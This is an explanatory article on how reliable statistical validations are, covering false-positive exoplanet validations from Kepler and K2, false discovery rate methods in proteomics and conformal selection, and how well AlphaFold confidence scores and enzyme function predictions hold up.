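A false alarm here is a signal produced by the instrument. For a strong signal, the chance of a false alarm is negligible. But the evidence for Kepler-452b is four weak transits, and a few kinks in a four-year light curve can easily line up at regular intervals by chance. Mullally and colleagues print the dips of Kepler-452b next to those of a known false alarm, without labels, and a reader can't tell by eye which is which.

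To find out how common false alarms are, they used data that should contain no transits. Kepler scientists had turned the light curves upside down, so that real dips became bumps, and had separately shuffled blocks of data so that real transits no longer fell at regular intervals. They then ran their vetting program, the Robovetter, on the signals that remained. Among weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, the program rejected 98.3 percent of these false alarms.

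The real data contained 3,341 such signals, nearly all of them noise, so the base rate problem arises here too. The Robovetter rejected 3,274 and kept 67 as candidates. At an error rate of 1.7 percent, about 56 false alarms should have passed, leaving only about 11 real signals among the 67, or 16 percent.

The 16 percent depends heavily on which signals count as comparable to Kepler-452b. Among signals from quieter, Sun-like stars, the share that are real rises to about 50 percent. Counting only those that the Robovetter scored at least as highly as Kepler-452b raises it to 92 percent, but that figure comes from just nine candidates, and one more or one fewer false alarm in the simulations would change it by 8 percentage points. Mullally and colleagues conclude that Kepler-452b should go back to being a candidate, because every estimate is below 99 percent and none is precise enough to establish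 a share that high.

This objection does not apply to most validated Kepler planets, because the two largest lists accepted only signals well above the noise. *Re-evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets from Kepler* (Burke, Mullally and colleagues, 2019), by the same five researchers, examines the exceptions. For signals as strong as Kepler-452b's, with as many transits, they estimated 0.86 false alarms for every planet, so the probability that such a signal is a planet is about 54 percent. This supports the earlier result but is not an independent check of it, because both studies used the same artificial data.

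Kepler-186f also fell below the threshold. Considered alone, it would have odds of 0.54 false alarms to one planet. Because its star has several other planets, Burke and colleagues divided these odds by 14, which gives a 96 percent probability that it is a planet, compared with more than 99.7 percent in the original announcement. Even 96 percent may be too high, because the adjustment assumes that false alarms fall randomly among stars, and Mullally and colleagues note that some stars and some parts of the detector produce far more of them than others.

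The verdict can change even without new observations. Kepler scientists processed the same four years of data several times, and the measured strength of a signal varied from one version to the next. Kepler-186f fails the 99 percent test and Kepler-441b passes it with the final version, but Burke and colleagues found that the previous version would reverse both results. They list five planets, including Kepler-441b, that reprocessing might push below the threshold.

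### When two methods judge the same signals

Since these errors came from particular assumptions, a method with different assumptions might catch them. Armstrong and colleagues compared their classifier with updated vespa results for the Kepler catalogue. The two agreed in 73 percent of cases on whether a signal was more likely to be a planet or a false positive. For 399 signals, vespa gave a false positive probability of 1 percent or less, while the classifier gave a planet probability of 1 percent or less. The Kepler catalogue already listed 375 of them as false positives. In 31 cases the classifier strongly favoured a planet and vespa a false positive, and 24 of those were confirmed planets.

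The comparison is not entirely fair to vespa. Vespa is meant only for signals that have passed other tests, and many of the 399 had obvious faults, such as a clear eclipse by another star or a dip from the wrong position. A low number from vespa would not have been enough to validate them. The classifier had also learned from the catalogue's labels, so those labels are not a neutral standard for comparing the two. The comparison does show that vespa's result can be badly wrong when someone skips the preliminary tests, which is roughly what happened with K2-92b.

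The classifier also exposed two errors among the planets used to train it. It gave a planet probability below 1 percent to two signals that the NASA Exoplanet Archive listed as confirmed. One was already officially designated a false positive, and the other almost certainly came from a background star.

Because the two methods disagreed so often, Armstrong and colleagues validated a new planet only if vespa agreed, which cut their list from 83 to 50. *Identification of the Top TESS Objects of Interest for Atmospheric Characterization* (2023) uses a weaker rule. It checks vespa and TRICERATOPS against each other but gives more weight to TRICERATOPS when they disagree, so a negative vespa result is less likely to prevent an acceptance.

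### What better vetting would have caught

Astronomers who validate planets mainly reply that the fault lay in the preparation. Before publishing their own K2 list, Mayo, Vanderburg and colleagues (2018), in *275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars*, checked the six false planets from the 2016 catalogue. They measure each dip in several apertures, which would have exposed K2-78b and K2-92b. Their data processing and their search for second eclipses at any point in the orbit would have exposed K2-82b. To avoid repeating the other three errors, they stopped using the mixed brightness measurements that had distorted the stars' sizes and refused to validate anything wider than eight Earths unless velocity measurements ruled out a star. They also lowered the validation threshold from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

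The reply is convincing for the errors it addresses. The aperture test would probably have caught K2-256b too, and the size limit would have excluded Kepler-854b. But the lower threshold would have made little difference, since five of the six false planets had stated false-positive probabilities at most slightly above 0.1 percent. The size limit would also not have excluded K2-399 b, which appeared to be only about six times as wide as Earth. Mayo and colleagues also examined 68 planets that others had already validated, and 15 failed the new rules, though this does not show that those 15 are false.

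Newer programs incorporate some of these lessons. TRICERATOPS, for example, accounts for neighbouring stars, but it still depends on the catalogue it receives. *Vetting and False Positive Analysis of TOI 864.01* (2026) describes a TESS candidate that TRICERATOPS gave a 25 percent probability of being a false positive, because the catalogue lacked a companion star only 0.04 arcseconds from the target. Sharp imaging had revealed the companion, and when it is included, the signal is very probably an eclipsing binary.

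Some astronomers now also report how narrowly a planet passed. *Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets* (2026) averages each false positive probability over 20 runs, because the program's random sampling gives a slightly different result each time. One planet's average was 1.37 percent, against a limit of 1.5 percent, and the paper describes that planet's validation as marginal.

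### Why the number of refutations is not an error rate

Defenders of validation can also point out that few validated planets have been refuted. The two largest Kepler lists together contain 2,135 validated planets, and the K2 list had grown to 307 by 2018. Eleven refutations among roughly 2,400 planets is less than 0.5 percent, well below the promised limit of 1 percent.

But astronomers have never tested most of those 2,400 planets in a way that could have refuted them. If they had tested only 200 that way, for example, eleven failures would be a rate of 5.5 percent. Even that rate would not apply to the rest of the list, because astronomers do not choose planets for rechecking at random.

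Astronomers chose some of these planets for reasons that made an error more likely to turn up. Niraula and colleagues concentrated on the four Kepler planets whose recalculated sizes stood out most. K2-399 b attracted attention because it appeared to lie in the "Neptunian desert", a range of sizes and orbits in which astronomers have found very few planets. Such an object is exciting if it is real, but because real ones are rare, it is also more likely than most to be a mistake.

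Other reasons have to do with what telescopes can measure. Large planets around bright stars are the easiest to test. Shporer and colleagues needed only about 100 metres per second of precision to recognize that their three objects were stars. For a small planet, a measurement that coarse could rule out a star orbiting the target, but not a neighbouring binary whose light leaks into the aperture. Most of Kepler's small planets orbit stars too faint for a more precise measurement.

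The false positive rate also varies with planet size. Armstrong and colleagues' classifier gave Kepler signals at least 15 times as wide as Earth an average planet probability of 3 percent, compared with 67 percent for those two to four times as wide. An error rate measured on giants would therefore be a poor guide to the rate among the small planets that make up most of the list, and could easily be too high.

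Rechecking is also uneven because astronomers pay more attention to accepted planets than to rejected signals. *Rescuing Kepler's False Positives* (2026) is an exception. It argues that KOI-1623, a signal rejected in the Kepler catalogue, may be a planet orbiting one star of a triple system. A count of refuted planets leaves out planets that were wrongly rejected.

Testing a whole list of planets avoids the problem of selection. Lehmann and Vanderburg compared the timing of all the published K2 candidates they could compile and found that 43, nearly 2 percent, were false positives. Only one of the 43, K2-256b, had been validated. This is reassuring about validated planets, but the test detects only light leaking from another star, and only if Kepler also recorded that star. It would not have caught K2-399 b or any of the three warm Jupiters. Its result is therefore a minimum for one type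 of error. Estimating the total error rate would require a random sample of validated planets and a test that works on all of them, including the small planets around faint stars that led astronomers to use validation.

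## What does a false discovery rate promise about a list?

Proteomics laboratories, which identify the proteins in biological samples, routinely accept lists of many thousands of verdicts at a false discovery rate of 1 percent. This matches the astronomers' threshold for a single planet, but it applies to the whole list, so individual entries can be much less certain.

### The share of errors and its average

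Suppose a program accepts *R* cases from a batch and *V* of them are false. The *false discovery proportion* is *V*/*R*, or zero if the program accepts nothing. Finding this figure would mean checking every accepted case. No procedure can guarantee to keep it low, because if a batch contains no true cases, a single acceptance makes the proportion 100 percent, as Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) point out in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. They proposed limiting what they called the *false discovery rate*, which is the proportion's expected value over many repetitions of the procedure.

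The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the procedure, including those that return nothing. When a batch has no true cases, a procedure with a rate of 5 percent returns an empty list 95 times in 100 and a list of only false entries the other 5 times. The average is 5 percent, but anyone who receives a non-empty list has received only errors. In a large batch with many true cases, the proportion of false entries in one list is usually close to the rate, because chance variations mostly cancel out.

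### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability that a false case would by chance produce evidence at least as strong as the evidence observed. An analyst who accepts every case with a p-value up to 0.05 will accept about 500 of every 10,000 false cases.

Benjamini and Hochberg's remedy is to make the cutoff depend on how many cases look good. The analyst chooses a target rate *q* and sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the *i*-th p-value is *iq*/*m*. The analyst finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that case and all those ranked above it. With ten cases and a target of 5 percent, the limits rise in steps of 0.005:

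| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | no |

The procedure accepts four cases. The older Bonferroni correction, which limits the probability of even one false acceptance, compares every p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005 and accepts two. An analyst who uses 0.05 without correction accepts five.

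The limits come from estimating what share of the accepted cases are false. If all ten cases were false, a cutoff of 0.018 would let through 0.18 of them on average, which is 4.5 percent of the four accepted. A cutoff of 0.030 would let through 0.30, or 6 percent of five, which is over the target. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure accepts as many cases as it can while keeping this estimate within the target. They prove that the false discovery rate is then at most *q*, provided the p-values of the false cases are independent. Errors that tend to occur together therefore need separate treatment.

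Whether the procedure accepts a case depends on the other cases in the batch. Benjamini and Hochberg apply it to a trial of a heart attack drug with 15 comparisons, in which the p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095. Bonferroni's method does not accept the mortality claim, because its limit is 0.0033. Their procedure does, because the claim has the fourth-smallest p-value and the limit for that rank is 0.013. The three smaller p-values came from comparisons of allergic reactions and bleeding, which raised the limit for the mortality claim without adding evidence about deaths.

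The same feature means that adding easy cases to a batch can get a doubtful one accepted. Suppose someone adds ten obviously true cases to the ten in the table. The case with a p-value of 0.030 now ranks 15th of 20, so its limit is 0.0375 and the procedure accepts it. The 5 percent guarantee still holds for the 15 accepted cases together, but it doesn't cover the five from the original table on their own.

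### Why a 1 percent list has members that are much less than 99 percent sure

Suppose a list contains 10,000 accepted cases, of which 100 are false. If 80 of these errors lie among the 400 lowest-scoring cases, those 400 are wrong one time in five. The other 9,600 contain 20 errors, or about one in 480. The list's overall error rate of 1 percent is far too low for the lowest-scoring cases and too high for the rest.

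The *local false discovery rate* is the probability that a case with a particular score is false. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, writes it as

local rate at score *z* = *p*₀*f*₀(*z*) / *f*(*z*),

where *p*₀ is the share of false cases in the batch, *f*₀(*z*) is the density of false cases at that score, and *f*(*z*) is the density of all cases there. The rate for the list is the average of the local rates of its members. Since errors usually become more common towards the cutoff, the cases just inside it are worse than that average.

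Efron's example compares 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Seventeen genes had scores in one narrow band, where chance alone would have put about 2.7, so roughly 16 percent of them are probably false. A smooth curve fitted to all the scores gives 24 percent for the same band. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a target of 10 percent for the whole list, selects 60 genes. A rule that accepts only genes with a local rate of 20 percent or less selects 51.

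Neither list is close to complete. Efron estimates that about 420 of the genes really differ between the two groups, but most differ too little to stand out from the genes that don't. If researchers repeated the study, they could expect another list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. A low false discovery rate therefore doesn't mean another laboratory will obtain the same list.

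The local rate also depends on what people knew beforehand. Suppose 10 percent of genes are relevant, but biologists already thought one particular gene had a 50 percent chance of being relevant. A score that corresponds to a local rate of 40 percent for an ordinary gene would correspond to about 7 percent for this one.

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, repeated Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations and found settings in which the list kept its 5 percent rate while its last entry was false more than 30 percent of the time. They argue that an analyst should consider what each additional entry is worth. If one false lead does as much harm as nine true ones do good, a list with a rate of 10 percent has no net value, because the harm from its false entries cancels the benefit from its true ones. The analyst would do better to drop the weakest entries.

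Their alternative procedure limits the probability that the last accepted case is false. It accepts the *k* cases with the smallest p-values, choosing *k* to minimize *p*₍ₖ₎ − *ℓk*/*m*, where *p*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest p-value and *ℓ* is the limit. With the ten p-values above, it accepts two cases at a limit of 5 percent, four at 10 percent and five at 20 percent. It stops at two under the 5 percent limit because raising the cutoff from 0.004 to 0.018 would add two cases and up to 0.14 expected errors, which is 7 percent of the added cases.

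Analysts still mostly report the average rate, partly because the local rate is harder to estimate. Estimating it requires knowing how the scores of true and false cases are distributed, which is difficult to learn from a small batch. Soloff and colleagues avoid estimating the distributions directly, but they assume that cases are independent and that smaller p-values always mean stronger evidence. In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to commentators on the earlier paper, Efron proposes a sensible compromise in which the average rate is used to choose the list and the local rate to grade the entries within it. Proteomics software can report both. The field calls the local rate the posterior error probability and finds it more useful for judging a single match, according to *Transfer posterior error probability estimation for peptide identification* (Yi, Gong and Fu, 2020).

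Benjamini and Hochberg intended their method mainly for a few uses, one of which was screening, such as finding chemicals worth developing into drugs. Candidates that pass the screen go on to a second round of tests, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of that work that will be wasted. The rate is a poorer guide when people cite single entries from the list without testing them.

### Planting false sequences among the real ones

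To identify proteins, a laboratory cuts them into short chains called peptides. A mass spectrometer breaks each peptide apart and records the masses of its fragments as a spectrum. Software compares this spectrum with those predicted for the peptides in a database and reports the best match. Many best matches are wrong, for example because the actual peptide isn't in the database.

Analysts estimate the number of wrong matches by adding *decoys* to the database, usually the real sequences reversed or shuffled. They then match each spectrum to the sequence that fits it best, real or decoy, a method called *target-decoy competition*. A match to a decoy must be wrong, because the sample doesn't contain that sequence. If a wrong match is equally likely to be to a decoy or a real sequence, the number of decoy matches scoring above a cutoff is a good estimate of the number of wrong matches to real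 sequences above it.

Suppose 10,000 matches to real sequences and 99 matches to decoys score above the cutoff. The software discards the decoys and calculates

estimated false discovery rate = (99 + 1) / 10,000 = 1 percent.

The list just passes at 1 percent, with about 100 errors expected among the 10,000. One more decoy would have raised the estimate to 1.01 percent, and the software would have had to use a stricter cutoff.

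*A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy for false discovery rate* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2015) explains why the extra 1 is necessary. Suppose every match is wrong because someone loaded the wrong database. Half the time, the highest-scoring match is still to a real sequence. Without the extra 1, the software then counts one match to a real sequence and no decoys, estimates a rate of zero, and accepts the match. The actual false discovery rate is therefore at least 50 percent, whatever the target.

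Adding 1 is enough because it accounts for the decoy just below the cutoff. Each wrong match can be treated as a coin flip between a real sequence and a decoy. From the highest score down, an average of just under one wrong match to a real sequence comes before the first decoy. The same holds for each later gap between decoys, so 100 gaps contain about 100 of these wrong matches. The software extends the list as far as it can, so the next match below the cutoff is a decoy. If there are 99 decoys above the cutoff, that next decoy completes the 100th gap.

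The actual number of errors will vary around 100. If the coin flips are independent, it will usually lie between about 70 and 130, a false discovery proportion of 0.7 to 1.3 percent. He and colleagues complain that proteomics papers often confuse this proportion with the rate. The difference matters more for short lists. A list with no decoys needs at least 100 matches to pass at 1 percent, and three or more errors outscore the first decoy one time in eight. For fewer than about 100 identifications, He and colleagues recommend a looser target of 5 or 10 percent.

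They also tested the formulas on worm and human data, mixing reliably identified spectra with spectra they had altered so that no correct match was possible. At a target of 5 percent, the formula without the extra 1 allowed an error rate as high as 50 percent when there were few correct matches. The formula with the extra 1 kept the rate for peptides below the target.

It did not reliably keep the rate for individual spectra below the target, because spectra from the same peptide tend to be misidentified together. A rate for spectra doesn't carry over to peptides either. *The mzIdentML Data Standard Version 1.2, Supporting Advances in Proteome Informatics* notes that the field settled on 1 percent for matches between spectra and peptides, and that the rate for peptides is probably higher. Suppose 9,900 correct matches represent 3,300 peptides with three spectra each, while 100 wrong matches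 name 100 other peptides. The error rate is 1 percent for the matches but 2.9 percent for the peptides, since 100 of the 3,400 listed are wrong.

### Do the programs keep their stated rate?

Modern proteomics programs add many steps to the basic competition, and some are closed-source. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested whether lists that such programs report at a 1 percent false discovery rate contain about 1 percent errors. They used an *entrapment* test, which adds false sequences to the database without marking them as false. Outsiders can use these sequences to check the error estimate that a program makes from its own decoys.

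Suppose the database contains equal numbers of real and entrapment sequences, and the program accepts 10,000 sequences, including 60 from the entrapment set. At least 60 acceptances are false, so 0.6 percent is a lower bound. If wrong matches fall equally on both halves of the database, about 60 more errors should be among the real sequences, which gives an upper estimate of 1.2 percent. A stated rate of 1 percent lies between the two figures, so the test is inconclusive. The program passes if the upper estimate is below the stated rate and fails if the lower bound is above it.

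The simple upper estimate is often much too high. Wen and colleagues therefore made each entrapment sequence by shuffling one real sequence and compared the scores within each pair. Their estimate adds hidden errors only when the shuffled sequence outscores the real one. They checked the method on a mixture of 18 known proteins, using a database filled with castor bean sequences. Any castor bean match had to be wrong, and the number of such matches agreed closely with the estimate.

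They also found that only three of 17 published entrapment studies had used a valid calculation. Several studies had treated the lower bound as evidence that a program kept to its stated false discovery rate, even though the actual rate could be higher than the bound.

The results depended on how the spectrometer had collected the data. In data-dependent acquisition, the instrument selects peptides one at a time and breaks them up. The programs for this method generally kept their stated rate. Tide, Sage, MS-GF+ and MSFragger did so for peptides, and MaxQuant did so for proteins. In data-independent acquisition, the instrument breaks up everything within a range of masses, so each spectrum mixes fragments from several peptides. Wen and colleagues tested three programs for this method on up to ten datasets:

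| Program | Entries in the list | Kept its rate | Inconclusive | Exceeded its rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | peptides | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| DIA-NN | proteins | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| EncyclopeDIA | peptides | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| EncyclopeDIA | proteins | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Spectronaut | peptides | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Spectronaut | proteins | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Most of the inconclusive results are close to the stated rate, with estimates between about 0.7 and 1.5 percent for lists with a stated rate of 1 percent. The protein lists have more errors. EncyclopeDIA's contained at least 3.2 percent errors in every dataset and at least 6.7 percent in one. The two failures for peptides both came from measurements of single cells, which contain very little material. DIA-NN's error rate in those measurements was between 2.3 and 4.7 percent, and Spectronaut's was between 3.8 and 7.6 percent. These figures apply to the versions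 tested, such as DIA-NN 1.8.1, and later versions may differ.

A program that underestimates its false discovery rate can also look better than its competitors, because laboratories often compare programs by the number of discoveries they make at the same stated rate. For the single-cell data, DIA-NN's list of peptides at a stated rate of 1 percent was 48 percent longer than it would have been at an estimated actual rate of 1 percent.

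Dominik Madej and Henry Lam object that using shuffled entrapment sequences to test a program that relies on shuffled decoys is circular. If shuffled sequences behave unlike real errors, both the program and the test may be wrong in the same way. Wen and colleagues concede that the objection has some merit, but reply that the lower bound only requires the entrapment sequences to be absent from the sample. This reply is a good defence of the failures in the table. The passes are more vulnerable to the objection, although tests with sequences from other species, such as the plant *Arabidopsis*, gave similar results for several programs.

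Instead of using decoys, Madej and Lam (2025), in *Query Mix-Max Method for FDR Estimation Supported by Entrapment Queries*, add spectra from a foreign organism and search them against the original database. Every match to these spectra should be wrong, so their scores show what scores incorrect matches tend to get. In simulations, the method tended to overestimate higher error rates and slightly underestimate rates below 1 percent, where few foreign spectra score well enough to count. Its accuracy also depends on how closely the two organisms are related.

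### When decoys and real sequences stop being treated alike

A sample from the human gut contains proteins from so many microbes that the database used to identify them may hold nearly ten million sequences. A search that large produces many wrong matches that look good, and the strict cutoff needed to exclude them also removes correct ones. Many laboratories therefore run a first search to find plausible proteins, discard the rest of the database, and search the same spectra again against what remains.

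Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, show how this can invalidate the error estimate. Suppose the first stage keeps any protein with at least two matched peptides. Proteins in the sample pass easily because they have correct matches, but a decoy passes only if it gets two wrong matches by chance. The second database therefore contains many real sequences and few decoys. A wrong match is now much more likely to fall on a real sequence, so the decoy count drops even though the errors are still there.

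An ordinary entrapment test can miss the problem because the first stage removes entrapment sequences for the same reason. Yi and Fu showed this with 100 simulated datasets in which they knew every correct answer. The two-stage search exceeded its stated false discovery rate, but the ordinary test indicated that it had not.

They solve this by tying each entrapment sequence to a real one, so that the first stage must keep or discard both. The new test gave estimates close to the true error rate and exposed the faulty searches. Keeping each decoy with its real partner repairs the search itself in the same way. On two sets of human gut data, the repaired two-stage search kept its false discovery rate at 1 percent and found 26 and 52 percent more peptides than a single search. Searching in stages is therefore worthwhile, as long as every filter treats the known errors the same way as the sequences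 they stand for.

### Using a labelled sample instead of decoys

Nobody can make convincing decoys for most kinds of verdict, but people can often check some cases and use those labels to choose a cutoff for the rest. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) developed conformal selection, which uses the checked cases to limit the false discovery rate.

A model's ordinary confidence level is not enough, as a test on 41,127 compounds shows. About 3 percent of the compounds are active against HIV. A standard method gave each compound a set of possible answers and ensured that 90 percent of these sets contained the truth. For about 90 percent of the compounds, the set was "active or inactive", which can't be wrong. The permitted errors were therefore concentrated among the few compounds that the method called active, and about 80 percent of those calls were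 false. Even at 99 percent confidence, more than 35 percent of the active calls were false.

Conformal selection calculates a p-value for each unchecked case. In its simplest form, this is

*p* = (1 + number of checked false cases with a higher score) / (1 + number of checked cases).

The analyst then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values. Suppose people have checked 999 cases, and 5,000 remain unchecked. At some cutoff, the program would accept 250 of the unchecked cases, and 3 of the checked false cases score higher than the lowest-scoring of these. That lowest-scoring case has a p-value of 4/1,000. Multiplying this by 5,000 gives about 20 expected errors, or 8 percent of the 250, so all 250 pass at a target of 10 percent. The checked false cases serve as decoys, but they are real mistakes rather than artificial ones.

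The size of the checked sample limits what the method can accept. With 999 checked cases, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,000, which corresponds to 5 expected errors among the 5,000. At a target of 10 percent, the analyst must therefore accept at least 50 cases or none.

The guarantee holds for any prediction model, however poor, because a poor model produces a shorter list. With a target of 10 percent on the HIV data, the method selected about 26 of roughly 8,000 compounds on average. The false discovery rate was 9.6 percent, but the list contained only 8 percent of the active compounds. With a target of 50 percent, the method selected 240 compounds and found 41 percent of the active ones.

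These results are averages over 100 random divisions of the same dataset into training, checked and unchecked compounds. The random division ensures that the method's main assumption holds. This assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the checked and unchecked cases are alike, so their order carries no information. The HIV experiment therefore shows that the method works when exchangeability holds, but a laboratory can't use it to determine whether its own data satisfy the assumption. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) states the same condition before extending the approach to data that come in groups.

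A laboratory can satisfy this condition by drawing compounds at random from its library, testing them, and applying the rule to the rest of that library. But people often check cases they did not choose at random. Jin and Candès warn that chemists may have preferred certain kinds of compounds for earlier tests, and that the job applicants in a company's records may be better than this year's. The planets whose masses astronomers have measured are not a random sample either. A random sample also supports the guarantee only for the batch it came from. If the laboratory moves on to a new disease target, or if claims keep arriving from a program that changes over time, the old labels no longer guarantee the rate.

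## Can a confidence score stand in for an experiment on a protein?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Software can predict the shape from the order of the amino acids, and other programs predict what the protein does in the cell or whether a mutation in it causes disease. These predictions take far less time than experiments, which can last months or years, and they usually come with a score. How reliable a score is depends on what its developers compared it with and which proteins they tested it on.

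### AlphaFold's score for each amino acid

AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a predicted structure a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". The test itself takes pairs of atoms that lie close together in a known structure and finds the share of those distances that a prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the length of a typical chemical bond.) The result is the average of the four shares, so shares of 70, 85, 95 and 98 percent give 87.

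*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains that the developers trained one part of the network to predict the test result, using crystal structures as the reference. For a new protein, which has no known structure to compare with, the same part estimates what the result would be. A score of 90 therefore means an expected agreement of about 90 percent, not a 90 percent chance that the amino acid is in the right place.

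The AlphaFold Database labels confidence scores of 90 or more "very high", 70 to 90 "high", 50 to 70 "low" and below 50 "very low". *Fold or flop* (2026) stresses that the score reflects local accuracy only. Two halves of a protein can each be correct while their relative position is wrong, so the database shows a separate estimate of that error.

### How well the predictions match crystals

Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, found that the confidence score was too high about as often as it was too low and had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual test result. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared the predictions with experimental data more directly. Crystallographers use X-rays to produce a map of the electrons in a crystal, then fit a model of the protein into the map. If a prediction differs from the published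 model, the error could be in the published model. The group therefore recalculated 102 maps using AlphaFold predictions instead of the published models, so any remaining bias should favour AlphaFold.

The published models matched these maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. The group also measured how far the predicted position of each amino acid's central carbon atom was from its published position:

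| Score | Median error | Share with an error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10 percent |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22 percent |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33 percent |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77 percent |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5 percent |

The last row is a control. Even two experiments on the same protein don't agree perfectly, because proteins are flexible and neighbouring molecules in a crystal can push them into slightly different shapes. The errors for the amino acids with the highest confidence scores are about twice as large as this variation.

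Some of the error builds up over long distances. The predicted distance between two atoms was typically off by 0.1 Å when they were close together and by 0.7 Å when they were about 50 Å apart. Details were sometimes wrong too. Among amino acids with scores of at least 70, 20 percent had a side chain (the part that differs between amino acids) in a different position from the published one, and 7 percent had one in a position clearly incompatible with the map. AlphaFold was no more reliable for 733 amino acids that the original publications had singled out for discussion, of which 7 percent were also clearly incompatible.

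Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold's predictions are "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and that researchers should verify structural details by experiment. AlphaFold also leaves out much of what surrounds a protein in the cell, such as metal ions and drug molecules, which can change the protein's shape.

The evidence on the other side is strong. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), written at Google DeepMind, reviews a test on 215 hard crystal structures. The original teams needed an extra experimental technique to solve them, probably because no known structure was similar enough to use as a starting model. With AlphaFold predictions as starting models, software could begin solving 208 of the 215. For 87 percent of the structures, it then produced a model with at least half of the central carbon atoms within 2 Å of their published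 positions.

Terwilliger and colleagues drew their 102 maps from the same 215 structures. The two results are compatible because a starting model usually works if it is within about 1.5 Å of the true structure, and the X-ray data then correct its errors. If the prediction is badly wrong, the attempt usually fails and the crystallographer finds out. A biologist who downloads a predicted structure and never collects any data gets no such warning.

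Other experiments test predictions outside crystals. Chemists can link amino acids that lie close together inside living cells and check whether a predicted structure allows those links. In one such study, high-confidence predictions for proteins without an experimental structure were consistent with 92 percent of the links, within the 89 to 99 percent range usual for experimental structures. Another study looked at 904 human proteins whose published structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which examines proteins in solution. The prediction fitted the data significantly better than the published structure in 30 percent of cases, and the published structure fitted better in only 2 percent.

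A high average accuracy in these tests doesn't carry over to the whole database. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 86 percent of amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36 percent across all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring regions probably have no fixed shape, so a low score there is useful information. Researchers often use the score to decide what to leave out. For example, *Investigating enzyme function by geometric matching of catalytic motifs* (2026) searches predicted human structures for the active sites of enzymes but ignores amino acids that score below 70.

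A prediction can also go out of date. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures, or 3 percent, conflicted with the current version of UniProt, the sequence database that AlphaFold's input came from. The confidence score can't reveal this error, because it applies to the sequence AlphaFold received. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* that the database had fallen several years behind, and they describe the update that realigned it with UniProt.

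### What 453 enzyme predictions were worth

UniProt also records what proteins do. Curators have examined the entries in its reviewed part, Swiss-Prot. Software fills in the entries in the much larger unreviewed part, TrEMBL, mostly by copying the function of a protein with a similar sequence. This copying can spread mistakes. Estimates of the share of UniProt proteins linked to experimental data range from less than 0.5 percent to 15 percent, according to *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

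Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, have a four-part code called an EC number. The first part gives the general type of reaction, and the last usually specifies the exact substance involved. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network, DeepECtransformer, to predict this code from a protein's sequence. They used about 22 million enzymes from UniProt, and at most about 1 percent of these came from its reviewed section. On about two million sequences kept out of training, 97 percent of the predicted codes matched the database.

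They then applied the program to 1,569 poorly understood proteins of *Escherichia coli*, one of the most studied bacteria, and it predicted codes for 464. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked 453 of these predictions against databases and published experiments. In 136 cases UniProt already listed the function, and in 27 the prediction was less precise than the existing entry. They examined the other 290 by hand. The final result was:

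| Judgement | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but already in UniProt | 136 | 30 percent |
| Correct but less precise than the existing entry | 27 | 6 percent |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1 percent |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9 percent |
| Wrong, with published evidence against it | 119 | 26 percent |
| Wrong, with the same code repeated for many proteins | 126 | 28 percent |

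The program got 166 predictions (37 percent) right and 245 (54 percent) wrong. Even the correct ones are weak evidence that it can discover functions. Of the 136 that UniProt already listed, 121 had exactly the same code there, and 87 percent of those codes were already in the version used for training. Among the 290 predictions that would have given biologists different information, the curators could confirm only 3. If all 42 uncertain ones also proved right, 84 percent of the 290 would still be wrong.

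A biologist would avoid many of the errors by considering the rest of the organism. The program predicted that the protein YjhQ makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* doesn't produce mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes needed to make it. The program also predicted that YrhB does the same job as another protein, QueD, but bacteria without a working *queD* gene lose that activity, so YrhB can't be doing it. In other cases, the program failed to distinguish related proteins that had evolved to act on different substances.

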